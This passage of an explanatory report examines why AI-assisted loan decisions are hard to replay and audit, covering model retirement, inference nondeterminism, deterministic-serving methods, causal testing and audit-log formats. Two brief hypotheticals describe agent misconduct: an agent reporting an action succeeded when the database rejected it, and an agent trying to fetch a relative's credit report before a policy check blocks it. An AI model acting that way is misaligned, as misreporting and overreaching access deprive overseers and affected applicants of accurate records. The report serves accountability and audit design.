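A lender that receives a trace should therefore usually keep it, if the contract allows this and the lender protects the trace like the rest of the file. The lender should also label the trace so that someone reading it in 2028 doesn't mistake it for a finding about cause. For a full trace, the label could be "Text the model generated before its answer; not established as the cause of the decision". For a summary, the lender should add that another model wrote it and that the lender never saw the original. For an encrypted block, the label could be "Unreadable without the provider".

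## Why an old decision often cannot be re-run after a model update

The applicant's lawyers would like to test whether the disputed debt caused the refusal. They would run the model on the original input, confirm that it still recommends refusal, then remove the debt and run it again. The first step is a replay, which puts the same input through the same model to see whether it produces the same output. A replay needs the model's weights, the request settings, all the text the model received, and the hardware and software that ran the model. Any one of these can change or disappear even if the others are kept.

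### How long a model stays available

If the lender's software had requested the model by its alias, gpt-5, a later replay might have run on newer weights without warning. A model's retirement is easier to notice. For example, a request to a retired Claude model fails with a "not found" error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

An undated model name can be an alias for a dated snapshot or the only name listed for the model. Claude Opus 4.5 has both a dated and an undated name, and Anthropic will retire the two together in January 2027. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models under undated names only, so a reader in 2028 can't tell from the name alone how old the weights were.

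Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027, and gave no reason in its list for the shorter notice.

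| Model | Date in the snapshot's name | Shutdown | Time between | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |

The applicant goes to court 18 months after the refusal. Any of these three models would have been retired by then, even if the lender had decided her case on the day the model was released. Some models last longer, such as the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which will have been available for about 29 months when it is retired. But Anthropic has not committed to keeping any of its current models available after 9 November 2027, so a lender that had picked the newest Claude model instead could not be sure it would still be available in May 2028.

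OpenAI announced the end of the lender's model on 11 June 2026, nearly five months before the refusal, so the lender could have known that the model it used to decide her case would soon be shut down. Software can read a model's shutdown date, where OpenAI has set one, from the same service that lists the available models. A recorder could copy that date into each record so that the lender would know how long it had left to run tests.

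A model that Anthropic has retired may still be available from another company. Anthropic's retirement dates cover only the platforms it operates, and Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate. Re-running a decision there would use a different combination of hardware and software, which can change the output.

Customers can also lose access to a provider's model that they have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples, such as a lender's past decisions. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they were based on, even though the customer paid for the training. From 6 January 2027, its remaining self-service customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs, so a lender could not train a replacement that way.

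Retraining the old model would not bring back the same weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the data, code, software versions, hardware and random numbers drawn during training among the things that determine a trained model. The random numbers can depend on how the work was distributed among machines. A near copy might agree with the old model on most applicants but disagree on the one whose decision is being re-run.

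### Preserved weights without access

A company may keep a model after retiring it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but it does not promise to let anyone use them. The obstacle is the cost of keeping models available, which Anthropic says grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

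Anthropic has made an exception for one retired model. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, remained available to paying users of the Claude app and to developers who ask for access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company says it will grant these requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 for its character and its popularity with users and researchers, but does not commit to doing the same for other models, so an ordinary model once used to assess loans may not remain available.

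OpenAI's deprecation policy contains no promise to preserve weights, but developers may "in some cases" be able to arrange dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them, through the sales team after a shutdown. A large bank might do this for a model behind thousands of disputed decisions. A lender would have little reason to pay for it to re-run one applicant's case, and the applicant might have no way to compel the lender to do so.

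Preserving a model still matters to a court, because the provider could then comply with an order to run it. But the provider would run the test on its own machines, and the court would have to take the provider's word that the weights and the rest of the stack were the original ones, unless someone had recorded a fingerprint of them beforehand.

### Settings and stored text

Even if the weights are still available, the operator must send the request with the same settings. The most important of these have been the ones that control randomness.

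The probability of each candidate token i comes from a score zᵢ that the model computes:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. If "refuse" has a score of 2, "approve" has a score of 1, and these are the only possible tokens, then "refuse" has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of "refuse" approaches 100%, so engineers call the setting that always picks the highest-scoring token "temperature zero". Two related settings limit which tokens can be picked. Top_k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

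Anthropic removed all three settings from version 2026-10-21 of its API, the interface through which programs send requests. A saved request that sets the temperature produces an error under that version. Earlier API versions still accept the settings for some older models, but reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later. An operator therefore needs to know both the model and the API version it used before it can resend an old request.

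Developers who want more consistent answers from a new Claude model can only ask for them in the prompt. They can't force the model to take its top choice at every token, so a single replay may differ from the original text through chance alone. An operator can still estimate how often the model would have refused by running it many times.

When a sampler draws at random, it uses a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose sequence of numbers is determined by a starting value called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a sampled output is repeatable if the generator's state, the weights, the context, the sampling method and the arithmetic are all the same. Saving the seed preserves only the generator's state.

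Part of the text can also disappear if the operator never kept it in its own files. OpenAI let developers store a reusable prompt on its servers and refer to it by an identifier. In June 2026 it announced that it would shut this feature down on 30 November, 27 days after the refusal, and told developers to move the text into their own code. If the lender kept its policy in such a prompt and recorded only the identifier, that identifier no longer retrieves the policy after the shutdown.

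An agent's input also depends on the outside world. A useful replay must give the lender's agent the stored credit report instead of letting it fetch the 2028 version, which lacks the disputed debt. Hydari and Iqbal recommend the same treatment for retrieved documents, memory and the list of available tools. In workflow engines, which restart interrupted software, "replay" instead means reusing the model's stored output without running the model again.

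### Why identical requests can get different answers

Even with the same weights, the same text and temperature zero, a model's output often varies between runs, because computers round numbers and the rounding can differ each time.

A floating-point number, the kind that models calculate with, has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the rest. The order of a sum can therefore change its result. A computer working at ordinary precision gives

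(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a longer example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

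A language model does an enormous number of such sums on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The lab found that varying answers from language models are mostly not caused by these calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time.

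The order of addition can change with demand from other customers. A server saves time by processing requests together in batches, which grow and shrink with demand. The programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. With a small batch, for instance, a kernel may need to split each sum into pieces and combine them at the end to avoid leaving parts of the chip idle. The applicant's data never mixes with anyone else's, but the rounding in her calculation can depend on how busy the server was at 14:02.

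*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reports that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct outputs, which first diverged at token 103. When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

Testing one prompt can't show how often a decision would change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities shifted when the same prompts were run in batches with different other prompts, using four models on several types of chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. A model that gives "refuse" a probability of 0.999 will therefore almost certainly choose it again. In a borderline case, where the applicant has most reason to sue, the model is much less likely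 to repeat its choice.

Reasoning makes the final answer even harder to reproduce, because the model generates a long text before reaching it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had very little in common after the first token that differed. A different sentence early in the reasoning might lead to the same recommendation with different wording, or to a different recommendation.

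A model's actions can change as well as its wording. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a model called a function differently for two of 188 requests, about 1%, when only the batch had changed. The task's outputs were short and fairly constrained.

Qi and colleagues also found that a request running alone, which normally gives the same bits each time, gave varying results on one type of Nvidia chip when using a default component for computing attention. At the 280th token of one answer, a candidate's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, putting it below another candidate's. The variation stopped when the researchers switched that component off. An operator therefore has to test its own setup before relying on it.

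The software around the kernels can also change the result. *Vosti* (2026) points out that this software determines how a long prompt is divided, which cached results are reused and which requests run together. If it passes a kernel a different input, even a consistent kernel will return a different result.

### The price of repeatable answers

Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem directly but give up many of the shortcuts that make GPUs fast. They also slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues measured this in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. It generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests in progress, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

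The LLM-42 system generates text at full speed and checks it afterwards. For each request that needs a repeatable answer, it runs recent tokens through the model again in fixed-size blocks and shows the user only text that has passed this check. Kernels generally add numbers in the same order for batches of the same shape, so the check always gives the same result. If the check produces a different token at some position, LLM-42 keeps everything before that point, adopts the checked token, discards the rest and resumes. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the check, since rounding differences left in the cache could alter later tokens.

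Small blocks use the GPU inefficiently, but a mismatch in a large block means repeating more work. When each request had its own block, the repeated work rose from about 7% with 32-token blocks to 46% with 256-token blocks. LLM-42 avoids this tradeoff by checking small blocks from several requests together.

BlockLock prevents the mismatch instead of repairing it. It pads each request to one of a few standard lengths and keeps the number of requests in the batch constant, so the input shape stays the same and ordinary kernels suffice. *CoRun* (2026) describes a related method that processes each prompt separately, then generates text in a batch with a fixed number of places, which wastes computation when places are empty. When Qi and colleagues ran their own version of CoRun with four requests and 256 places, it took more than three times as long as ordinary batching, though a busy server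 would fill more of the places.

The newest of these methods, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), identifies the few values that the software uses to choose a kernel and fixes them in advance. It does this because many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and outputs vary when the software switches between them.

| Method | Measured by | Cost compared with ordinary running |
|---|---|---|
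| Batch-invariant kernels | Gond and colleagues | 24–36% lower throughput when processing requests in bulk |
| Batch-invariant kernels | *CoRun* | Up to 74% lower throughput |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Qi and colleagues | More than twice the latency |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times the latency per token |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency per token |
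| LLM-42, one request in 11 protected | Gond and colleagues | About 2% lower throughput |
| BlockLock, all requests padded | Qi and colleagues | 0.5–0.8% more latency in PyTorch, 5.4–6.9% in vLLM |

Throughput is the amount of text a server generates per second, and latency is how long the user waits. SGLang and vLLM are programs for running models, and PyTorch is a general machine learning library. The figures come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Each new method's designers also measured both their own method and the older ones they hoped to beat. Some workloads slowed down more than BlockLock's averages suggest, including a code-editing workload that took 43.5% longer. Even so, several groups can now get repeatable answers with far less loss of speed than the early methods caused.

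All of these methods make answers repeatable only on a single hardware and software setup, and a change of GPU or software version can bring the differences back. Qi and colleagues explicitly offer no guarantee across such changes. If the lender's decision had come from a repeatable system in 2026, a court's expert in 2028 would still need the same type of GPU, the same software and, for BlockLock, the same batch size to re-run it.

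The operator also has to use the method when it makes the original decision. Suppose a lender runs its model with ordinary kernels in 2026 and replays the decision with batch-invariant kernels in 2028. The replay will give the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the one the applicant received, because nobody recorded which requests shared the batch with hers.

### What a matching replay proves

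If the lender does have a repeatable system, and the stored input reproduces the stored output word for word, this proves that the input can yield that output on that stack. The match is useful evidence because altering only the credit report, or only the answer, would probably have broken it.

A successful replay does not prove that the model received that input on 3 November 2026. An employee could delete the disputed debt from the stored report, run the model again, and replace the old answer with the new one. If the model still recommended refusal, a later replay of the altered report would match the saved answer. Only an outside record, such as the credit bureau's copy, could rule this out.

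A match also does not show that the report was accurate, that the lender's policy was lawful or that the loan officer read anything before she clicked "confirm". It does not rule out bias either, because a biased model will repeat a biased decision.

When a system is not repeatable, a replay that matches the record is weaker evidence that the record is accurate, and its strength depends heavily on what has to match. A replay that ends in "refuse" is weak support if the model refuses most applicants anyway. Repeated runs are more informative. If 97 of 100 replays end in refusal, the recommendation was probably not an accident of sampling. With only 55 refusals, the recommendation may have been close to random, which the applicant's lawyers would want to raise in court.

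A mismatch between the replay and the original output is just as easy to misread. On an ordinary server, it may come from how requests were batched, so it isn't evidence of tampering. On a stack that has passed repeatability tests, it means something differs from the original run, but the replay can't show whether that is the text, the settings, the weights or an unnoticed software update.

### Estimating causes by changing one input

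The lawyers' experiment compares two sets of runs that differ only in whether the credit report includes the disputed debt. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 92 of 100 runs with the debt and in 31 of 100 without it. The debt would then raise the refusal rate by an estimated 61 percentage points, with a margin of sampling error of about 11 points. This would be much stronger evidence than any explanation the model wrote, because the experiment measures the debt's effect on the recommendation.

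The comparison has to change only the debt. The best substitute is a complete, ordinary-looking report like the one the bureau would have sent in November 2026 if the debt had never been there. The bureau's 2028 report would not work, because other entries will have changed too. A report with a blank line or a half-deleted table would also be a poor choice, because the model might respond to the odd format. Mahale similarly avoids simply removing steps from an agent's run, because removal puts the system in a situation it would not normally meet.

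The lender must also find out how much the result varies when nothing changes. It could run the original input in two separate sets of 100 and get, for example, 92 refusals in one and 86 in the other. If a change to the input then shifts the count by four, the lender cannot tell that shift from noise. Mahale calls this noise level the replay floor, and his rule is to report no effect smaller than the measured floor. More runs reduce the noise from random sampling. They may not remove differences caused by server load, so it makes sense to alternate changed and unchanged runs instead of doing one set in the morning and the other at night.

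A small or zero effect doesn't prove the debt was irrelevant. If the applicant's income was also below the lender's minimum, either fact might have been enough for refusal, and removing one would leave the recommendation unchanged. The lawyers would need to change both facts, separately and together, to find this out.

Re-running a decision is harder with an agent, because each step can affect the ones after it. Mahale illustrates this with an artificial chain of four steps. The second step, a retrieval, randomly sets a value a₁ to 0 or 1. The fourth, a tool call, sets a₃ equal to a₁ nine times in ten and to the opposite value otherwise. The outcome is y = ½a₁ + ½a₃, and the first and third steps have no influence on it.

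Suppose that in the original run a₁ and a₃ were both 1, so y was 1. To find out which step was responsible, an investigator redraws one step at a time and lets all later steps run afresh. Redrawing the retrieval lowers the average outcome to 0.5. Redrawing the first step does too, even though that step does nothing, because the retrieval comes after it and is also redrawn. Both steps therefore have an estimated effect of −0.5, and more runs will not separate them.

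The remedy is to hold the later random draws at the values they had in the original run. The useless first step then has an effect of exactly zero, and the retrieval keeps its effect of −0.5. But this method can also hide a real effect. In one run out of ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval's value, so changing a₁ from 1 to 0 changes a₃ from 0 to 1. The two changes cancel in y, and the retrieval appears to have no effect even though it is the decisive step.

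Something like this could happen in a real lending agent if a retrieved document directly supported approval but also caused a later checking step to raise a warning. However, Mahale's results come from constructed examples. He planned an experiment on a live regulated system but did not have access to one, so his work does not show how often such cancellations occur in practice.

Holding the random draws fixed requires a record of them or of the seed that generates them. It also works less well once the changed text has altered the model's probabilities. In one of Mahale's simulations, with a vocabulary of only 32 tokens, the probabilities in the two runs differed by 18%, meaning that 18% of the total probability would have to move between tokens to turn one set into the other. The best way of coordinating the two draws picked the same token 82% of the time, but reusing the same random number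 did so only 41% of the time. With an 18% difference, the best method gives 82% for any vocabulary, while the result of reusing the number varies widely with the vocabulary and the kind of change.

An operator of a hosted model rarely has any of this control, but it can still compare large sets of runs while the model is available, which in the loan case means before 11 December 2026. The lender could test the refusals most likely to be challenged and store the results, although it can't know in November which applicants will sue. Running the test on gpt-6.1-sol, the replacement that OpenAI recommends, would show how that model treats the debt but not how GPT-5 treated it.

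### Keeping an open-weight model

If the lender had used an open-weight model on its own computers, it could have kept the weights for as long as it liked. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. No provider could have retired that copy, removed its temperature setting or pointed its name at a different model. The lender could also have recorded the random seed and used one of the methods for repeatable answers from the start. One such method, LLM-42, would have let it apply the extra checking only to loan decisions and leave its marketing chatbot at full speed.

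The rest of the computing stack is harder to preserve. The lender would have to archive the model-running software, drivers, kernels and their configuration together, and keep a machine that can run them. GPUs break and go out of production. The old model may still run on a newer GPU, and comparing 100 runs with and without the debt would still be informative, but the lender could no longer count on an exact match with the 2026 output.

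Hatta argues that outsiders can't check how a model came to be from its published weights alone, because they can't rebuild it without its training data and code. This is a serious gap for someone investigating where a bias came from, but it matters much less for replaying a decision, since the weights determine the model's behaviour however they were produced.

Keeping the model creates a problem of trust that a hosted model partly avoids, because the lender would hold the weights, the software and the stored input, and could change any of them. A replay on the lender's machines would persuade the court only if a fingerprint of each, recorded in November 2026, still matched in 2028. If the lender instead rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, it again depends on that company's software and schedule, though it can download its own copy of the weights before the service closes.

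## What to store: fields, fingerprints and versions

By May 2028 OpenAI will have shut down the lender's model and probably deleted its own copy of the exchange, so the court will depend on what the lender's recorder saved on 3 November 2026. That record has to be detailed enough to answer the court's questions, and people have to be able to check and search it years later.

### The loan record, field by field

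| Field | What the recorder saves | Why | What rests on OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The full request as sent, minus the secret access key | Shows whether the disputed debt was in the text | That the model received all of it |
| Retrieved documents | The credit report as the bureau delivered it, with the time | The bureau has since changed the report | Nothing |
| Model identifier | The name the lender requested and the name in the reply | Shows which model the lender used | That this model ran |
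| Settings | Reasoning effort, output limit, truncation rule, API version | A replay needs them | That the servers applied them |
| Tool definitions | The operations offered to the model | Show what the model could have looked up | That the model received them |
| Code version | An identifier for the lender's code and its libraries | The code assembles the input and acts on the answer | Nothing |
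| Output | The complete reply, with token counts and any reasoning summary | The loan database contains only "refused" | That the model generated it, and that the counts and summary are accurate |
| Policy checks | Each rule applied, its version and the result | Show whether the lender followed its own policy | Nothing |
| Human approval | The officer's identity, the time and what was on her screen | Shows who approved the refusal and on what basis | Nothing |
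| Action and effect | The command sent to the loan database and the database's response | Show that the refusal took effect | Nothing |

The credit bureau may deliver its report as a structured file, which the lender's software converts into text for the model. The record should include both versions. If the bureau had marked the debt as disputed and the conversion dropped the mark, comparing the two would show that the lender's software caused the mistake. Similarly, if the request uses an identifier to refer to text on OpenAI's servers, the recorder has to save the text as well as the identifier.

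Tool definitions can explain why a model did not check something. If the lender's software offered no operation for looking up disputed debts, the model could not have checked for them. The code version matters because code runs after the model answers as well as before. A bug could turn "refer to a senior officer" into "refuse", and only the saved reply and the saved code together would show this.

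The record should also include actions that a policy check blocked. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose changes and a supervising program accepts or rejects them, logging every rejected proposal with the rule it would have broken. The applicant's lawyers would want to know, for example, if the lender's agent had tried to fetch a relative's credit report and the software had stopped it.

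Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend recording the approval as a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, because any program can write a name into a text field. They also separate the command that ran from its effect, which they define as the observable outcome, not the agent's interpretation of it. For example, an agent may report that it refused the loan even though the database rejected the command.

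The lender cannot check the entries in the table's last column. If OpenAI's servers had sent the request to a different model by mistake, the reply could still have carried the expected model's name. The applicant can check even less, since she has only the lender's word that the saved reply is the one OpenAI sent. A provider could let her confirm this by signing its replies. Without a signature, the reply's identifier is useful only while OpenAI still has its own copy to compare.

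### Four existing formats

There is no settled standard for records of AI decisions. Bindschaedler and colleagues defined eight fields for their recorder, and Ojewale and colleagues published a scheme that covers a model's full life cycle, from training data to incidents. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, gives monitoring tools common names for the data they collect, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to AI models. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

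| Format | Input and output | Model identifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Proposed action and effects in full, retrieved sources by hash | No field | Research prototype |
| Lifecycle scheme (Ojewale and colleagues) | Hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs | In the core of every event | Open-source proof of concept |
| OpenTelemetry | Full messages, if the operator chooses to capture them | Yes | In development |
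| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Hashes only | Optional | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 |

The flight recorder's eight fields are the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources consulted, the code in use, and any delegation from another agent. These would help the applicant find out who approved the refusal. But none of them records the model's name or settings, so a lender that recorded only these fields could not tell the court which model it had used.

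Ojewale and colleagues organise their scheme around changes to the system. When a bank puts a model into service, or changes the prompt template or generation settings, the log records an event. Human approvals and waivers are also recorded as events, with the person responsible, the reasons and the scope. To find the settings in force at 14:02 on 3 November, an investigator looks for the last configuration change before that moment. This avoids repeating the settings in every loan record, but if one change is missing from the log, the investigator will get the wrong settings for every decision until the next logged change. Including a hash of the current configuration in each decision record would reveal that a change was missing.

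OpenTelemetry's conventions come closest to covering the model's input and output, with names for input messages, output messages and tool definitions. However, OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that standard telemetry conventions leave out sensitive content such as prompts by default. A lender that installs a monitoring tool and never checks its settings may find two years later that it has kept response times and token counts but no text.

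The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and according to Wang (2026), that repository had no official release as of 21 August. Some tools don't follow the conventions. In a forum post, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a developer notes that Vercel's AI toolkit used its own names for prompts and replies, so other companies' monitoring tools needed a custom adapter to extract the text.

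Sharif's draft has 12 mandatory fields, which cover the agent's identity and software version, the type of action, the outcome and the time. The language model's identifier is optional. The draft allows input and output to be recorded only as hashes, so an operator that wants the text must keep it in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier. The draft also has checking software reject any record over 256 kilobytes, a limit that the full text of a long agent session would exceed many times over.

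The first version of Sharif's draft, from March 2026, was listed as an individual submission, which anyone can make to the IETF. Its competitors include *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), which defines a format for whole agent conversations, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), which describes how to audit work that agents pass to one another. A lender that adopted any of these in November 2026 would be guessing which one, if any, will become a standard. It makes more sense to save the ten fields in full and convert them to a standard format later, leaving out fields if necessary, because the lender can't add a field that it never saved.

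### Storing each piece once

Saving every request in full wastes storage, because most of the text in one request also appears in others. With content addressing, the recorder stores each document, prompt or tool definition once, under its own hash, and puts the hash in the decision record instead of the text. It computes the hash of each piece first and saves the piece only if the store doesn't already have it. Git, the program that most software developers use to track versions of their code, works this way.

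If the lender sends the same 6,000-token policy with 50,000 applications a year, content addressing reduces the space for the policy from about 1.2 gigabytes to 24 kilobytes. The saving is also large within a single agent session. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each step adds 5,000 tokens, and nothing drops out of the context. The request at step k then contains 5,000k tokens, and saving every request whole takes

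5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 5,000 × 20,100 = 100.5 million tokens.

Saving each piece once takes 200 × 5,000 = 1 million tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 4 megabytes instead of 402. Each request also needs an ordered list of the hashes of its pieces. The 200 lists contain 20,100 hashes, which add about 0.6 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

These lists are worth the space because they show what was in each request. If the agent's software dropped the lending policy at step 150, the policy's hash will be missing from that step's list. The recorder should also hash each complete request as sent. Anyone who later reassembles the request from its pieces can then confirm that it matches the original byte for byte, including anything the software inserted between them.

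Small variations can undo the saving, because changing a single character gives a piece a new hash and the store then keeps a second copy of the whole piece. If the lender's standing instructions begin with the current date and time, the store keeps another copy of the policy for every request. The recorder can avoid this by storing the fixed text separately from the values that vary.

Requests stored in pieces are also harder to read than requests stored whole, because a program has to reassemble them first. OpenTelemetry's designers had a related problem when their conventions recorded each message as a separate event. According to the database company Greptime (2026), long conversations produced large numbers of small events that were hard to query and connect. An operator that stores requests in pieces therefore needs a tool that displays the full request.

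Content addressing also helps detect changes. If somebody edits the stored credit report, its hash no longer matches the one in the decision record. An insider who can also edit the decision record could replace the hash, so systems also chain the records together.

Some designs store a hash of each source and leave out the text. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a library in which every conclusion links back through the model's output to its sources, and each source can appear as a hash alone. This suits operators that aren't allowed to copy confidential data, but a hash can verify a document only if somebody still has a copy. In the loan case, a hash of the credit report could show that the bureau's archived copy was the one the lender received, provided the bureau had kept it.

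Hashes don't always hide the text, either. Sharif's draft treats them as a privacy measure on the grounds that nobody can reverse them. This holds for a long credit report, but if the model can only output "refuse" or "approve", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches the stored hash.

### Canonical serialisation

A hash depends on the exact bytes, not on their meaning. JSON is the most common text format for structured data, and these two JSON texts record the same decision:

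`{"decision":"refuse","amount":5000}`

`{"amount": 5000, "decision": "refuse"}`

A program reads the same data from both texts, but their order and spacing differ, so their hashes are completely different. Suppose the lender's recorder hashed the first version and stored the record in a database that returns the second. In 2028 the check would fail, and the lender would appear to have altered a record that nobody had changed.

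Canonical serialisation prevents this by giving the same data only one possible sequence of bytes. Sharif's draft requires a scheme for canonical JSON that sorts the names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in one fixed way. Both texts then become

`{"amount":5000,"decision":"refuse"}`

The draft forbids any other scheme, because two parties with different rules would compute different hashes for the same record. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead use deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers. This decision takes up 27 bytes in CBOR, compared with 35 in canonical JSON, but people need a program to read CBOR.

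Some differences remain under both schemes. Computers can store the "é" in "José" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two forms look identical, but neither scheme converts one to the other, so the recorder has to pick one for its own fields. Canonical JSON also treats every number as floating-point, with about 16 significant digits. A 20-digit account number could lose its last few digits, so the recorder should store it as text.

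The recorder can save and hash the exact bytes of the request that the lender's software sent, so the request doesn't need canonical rules. Those rules are for data that programs will take apart and write out again, such as the decision record's own fields.

The storage and recording time needed are small. When Bindschaedler and colleagues switched from plain JSON logs to their eight fields in deterministic CBOR, event size rose from 272 to 476 bytes, and the typical recording time fell from 20 to 6 microseconds. Because both the fields and the encoding changed, the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

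### Versions of prompts, policies and indexes

The decision record should include both the policy's version number and its hash. The number is a convenient name for the policy, but somebody can edit the file without changing the number. Ojewale and colleagues recommend treating prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned assets, with a record of who changed each one and when.

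Exceptions to a policy need the same care. Suppose that in October the lender's risk manager waived the minimum-income rule for existing customers until the end of the year. The policy text would not change, but an existing customer refused for low income in November would have a strong complaint. Ojewale and colleagues' scheme records the waiver as a separate event with a time limit, so an investigator who looks up the policy for 3 November would also find the waiver. The scheme also lets an industry add its own rules, such as requiring a recorded approval before a new version goes into service.

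Many systems choose documents for the model by searching an index, a structure that ranks stored passages by relevance to a question. Rebuilding the index can change the ranking even if the documents stay the same. The lender needs only the returned passages, in order, to establish what the model received. To find out why the search missed a relevant passage, such as a rule about disputed debts, the lender also needs the index version. Keeping every old index would take a lot of space, so an operator might instead keep hashes of each index's documents, along with the version and settings of the indexing software, and accept that a rebuilt index may rank a few passages differently.

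### Versions of an agent's memory

An agent's memory changes with use, often without anyone deciding to change it. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds version control to the memory of agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. Each time the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem logs the change, saves a snapshot of the whole memory and marks that snapshot as current. To undo a change, it restores an earlier snapshot and deletes all later versions.

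This deletion can destroy evidence. Suppose version 12 of the assistant's memory included the disputed debt when it recommended refusal, and an employee later asks the assistant to undo that note. ChronoMem restores version 11 and deletes version 12, the version the applicant's lawyers need. An operator that wants to keep evidence has to copy each version elsewhere before it can be deleted, or use a system that starts a new branch and keeps the old one. Su and colleagues leave branching to future work.

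Tests of ChronoMem also show why a decision record should include the exact identifier of the memory version, so that the system doesn't have to guess which one is meant. ChronoMem lets users describe the state they want in ordinary language, such as "go back to before the Paris trip". On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, its first choice was the right version in only 20.5% of cases. On a second test set, MemoryAgentBench, the figure was 33.4% according to the paper's table and 39.4% according to its text.

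Restoring an old version of a model's memory works better than telling the model to ignore what it learned later. The researchers gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the whole LoCoMo history and told it to answer as if the later part had never happened. It scored 19.3% on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with 36.1% when ChronoMem restored the old memory. Both scores are low, ChronoMem's partly because it often restored the wrong version. Still, the lender shouldn't expect its 2028 assistant to reconstruct what it had in memory in November 2026.

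Saving a full snapshot of the memory at every write duplicates most of it, much as saving every request whole duplicates most of the conversation. Content addressing would work here too, storing each note once and each version as a list of the notes' hashes.

### Hashes of model weights

A lender that runs an open-weight model can record a hash of the weights. Large models come in several files, so the usual method is to hash each file, list the hashes, and hash the list. The list should also cover the smaller files that affect the output, such as the one that defines how text becomes tokens. Ojewale and colleagues say training software should log details including model checksums, which serve the same purpose.

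A signature on this hash is more useful the more independent the signer is of the lender. If the model's developer signed and published the hash, the lender can show that its files are the ones the developer released. The lender's signature alone shows only that the lender vouches for the files, which the court could assume without it. Converting the weights to a smaller number format changes the hash, so a lender that converts a model needs to record the hashes from before and after the conversion, along with the program it used.

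The hash also identifies only files on a disk, so it doesn't show which model answered a particular request. The recorder can partly fix this by having the software that runs the model compute the hash when it loads the weights and add it to every decision record. The lender can't compute the hash of a hosted model.

### Changes in the record format

The format of the records will also change before 2028. Between March and August 2026, Sharif added a mandatory field that shows whether the software wrote a record before, during or after the action, so a record that satisfied the March version fails the August one. OpenTelemetry renamed the AI provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, one of several changes that Greptime lists across five successive versions. A search for only the new name will miss every older record.

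Different programs can also use different versions on the same day. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says existing tools should keep producing their old version by default and offer the newest as an option. This protects dashboards that depend on the old field names, but a lender with two monitoring tools may get two sets of names for the same loan.

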